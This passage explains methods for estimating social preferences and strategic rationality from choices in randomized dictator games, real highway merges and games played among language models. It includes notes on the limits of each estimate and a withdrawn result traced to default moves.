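If an agent is ahead under every option and feels guilt of g per unit of its lead, its reward is (1 − g) times its own payoff plus g times the other's, so it behaves exactly like an altruist with λ = g/(1 − g). If it is behind under every option and feels envy of e per unit of the gap, it behaves exactly like a spiteful agent with λ = −e/(1 + e). The same person can therefore look kind in one experiment and hostile in another, even if their preferences stay the same.

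In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin allowed for this by letting the weight on the other person's payoff depend on who was ahead and on whether the other person had misbehaved. Using softmax choice, they estimated that people who were ahead put a weight of about 0.4 on the other's payoff and 0.6 on their own, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. For people who were behind, the weight on the other's payoff was close to zero. A single λ would fall between these values, and where it fell would depend mostly on which situations the experimenter included.

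### Dictator games with random payoffs

One remedy is to vary the payoffs so widely that the motives can be told apart. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025, *Inferring Hidden Motives*) did this with dictator games in which the chooser picks one of two ways of dividing points. They drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible combinations. In their main experiment, 73 students in groups of four to eight took turns choosing and predicting one another's choices. Each student gave about 120 responses and had eight seconds for each.

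Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions, scoring each on fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The best-scoring function had separate terms for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and an exponent that made large payoffs count more than proportionally. A function with only self-interest and altruism, the counterpart of a single λ, scored worse. Altruism was largely unrelated to envy and guilt across people, so someone might want to come out ahead and still prefer the other person to do well.

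On average, people weighted their own payoffs about three times as heavily as the other person's. Most people had a positive altruism weight, but 27% had a negative one, which would mean they preferred the other person to get less.

The 27% may overstate how common spite is. About 16% of people had a negative weight on their *own* payoffs, though few people want less for themselves. The students received course credit instead of money, so a careless or playful choice cost them no money. With so few rushed decisions per person, some estimated weights will be negative by chance. In a test on 945 simulated pairs, the correlation between true and estimated altruism was 0.76, which leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

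The fitting had the familiar ambiguity between noise and the scale of the rewards, and without a further constraint the search often failed to converge. Stanley and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large weights, which they acknowledge pulls the estimates slightly towards zero.

A second experiment used four computer-controlled characters whose motives were known, because they were programmed to be utilitarian, selfish, competitive or self-denying. In it, 83 people watched the characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. A model in which people use Bayesian inference to learn how self-interested and altruistic others are predicted the participants' guesses much better than a model without learning. It also predicted them better than models in which people sort others into a few types, such as good and evil. This comparison is less fair, because Stanley and colleagues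 fitted the Bayesian model's prior to each participant but fixed the priors of the type-based models in advance.

The recipient in a dictator game makes no move, so again there is no equilibrium to solve for and no recipient policy to plug in. Such games measure motives cleanly, but they cannot test how well a method handles people who respond to one another.

### Drivers merging into traffic

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true rewards. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) studied real drivers at a forced merge, where a car whose lane is ending must move in front of or behind a car in the next lane. They used 30 recorded encounters to infer how much each driver cared about progress, comfort and safety, and tested the result on 15 others.

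The method assumes that drivers reason to different depths. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary, a level-1 driver responds noisily to a level-0 driver, and so on. The observer estimates each driver's level along with the rewards. For every candidate reward, the method solves a short chain of single-driver problems, each with one solution, so it predicts behaviour without finding an equilibrium.

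Tian and colleagues compared it with a method that assumes everyone is at level 1 and with one that fixes a leader and a follower in advance. The leader–follower method uses the other car's actual path, as if each driver had known it beforehand.

| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct predictions of who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated levels | 10.9 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.4 | 73% |
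| Leader and follower | 24.0 | 60% |

With 15 test encounters, these percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions, so the lead over the level-1 method may be only three encounters. Tian and colleagues did not test a QRE method on the driving data.

The methods also gave different estimates of what the drivers wanted. With estimated levels, the driver who had right of way appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort, but with everyone at level 1, mostly about safety and comfort. The leader–follower method gave two answers for this driver, depending on where the search started. The better predictions from estimated levels are a reason to prefer that result, but they don't prove it right, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

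None of the three methods includes concern for the other driver. If a driver slows down out of courtesy to let another car in, the observer can only attribute this to a preference for safety or comfort.

### Language models as players

Researchers have started to fit the same models to artificial players that were not designed to make softmax choices over payoffs. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven language models played 1,855 games against one another. In the main bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge.

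Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated β without solving for an equilibrium. They assumed that each model initially put the probability of a challenge at 40% and updated it after every round based on the opponent's behaviour. They found the β that best explained the model's claims given those probabilities. This is a plug-in estimate that uses an assumed learning rule instead of observed frequencies. The estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

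They decline to treat these numbers as measures of rationality, for good reasons. The values in their softmax formula come from an earlier description of the game and differ from the payoffs the language models played for. A language model also samples its words with its own softmax rule, so β reflects both the model's preferences and its sampling temperature. Assuming that each language model bluffs at a fixed rate also predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium and QRE model they tried.

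The wording of the instructions affected the choices too. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in formal terms instead of as a story, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing with a low number rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. Neither family of methods can explain this change through the game's payoffs, because the payoffs were the same in both versions.

Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often used up their word limit before answering, and the software then recorded a default move as their choice. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns in the bluffing game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, and the first version of the paper reported a β of 1.10 for Kimi K2 that mostly reflected these default moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the result after they read the raw transcripts and found the error, which was not visible in the estimate itself.

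The prisoner's dilemma also shows how leaving out altruism can distort estimates of β. About 90% of the valid responses were cooperative, yet the estimates of β for the remaining models were all essentially zero, which would mean that they chose at random. The assumed values mostly favoured defection against a cooperative partner, so no positive β could account for so much cooperation. The game had the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this comparison, so a player with λ above about 0.61 prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, even in a single round. A selfish player might also cooperate to keep the partner cooperating in later rounds. The models' partners nearly always cooperated, so the records contain little evidence about which explanation is right.
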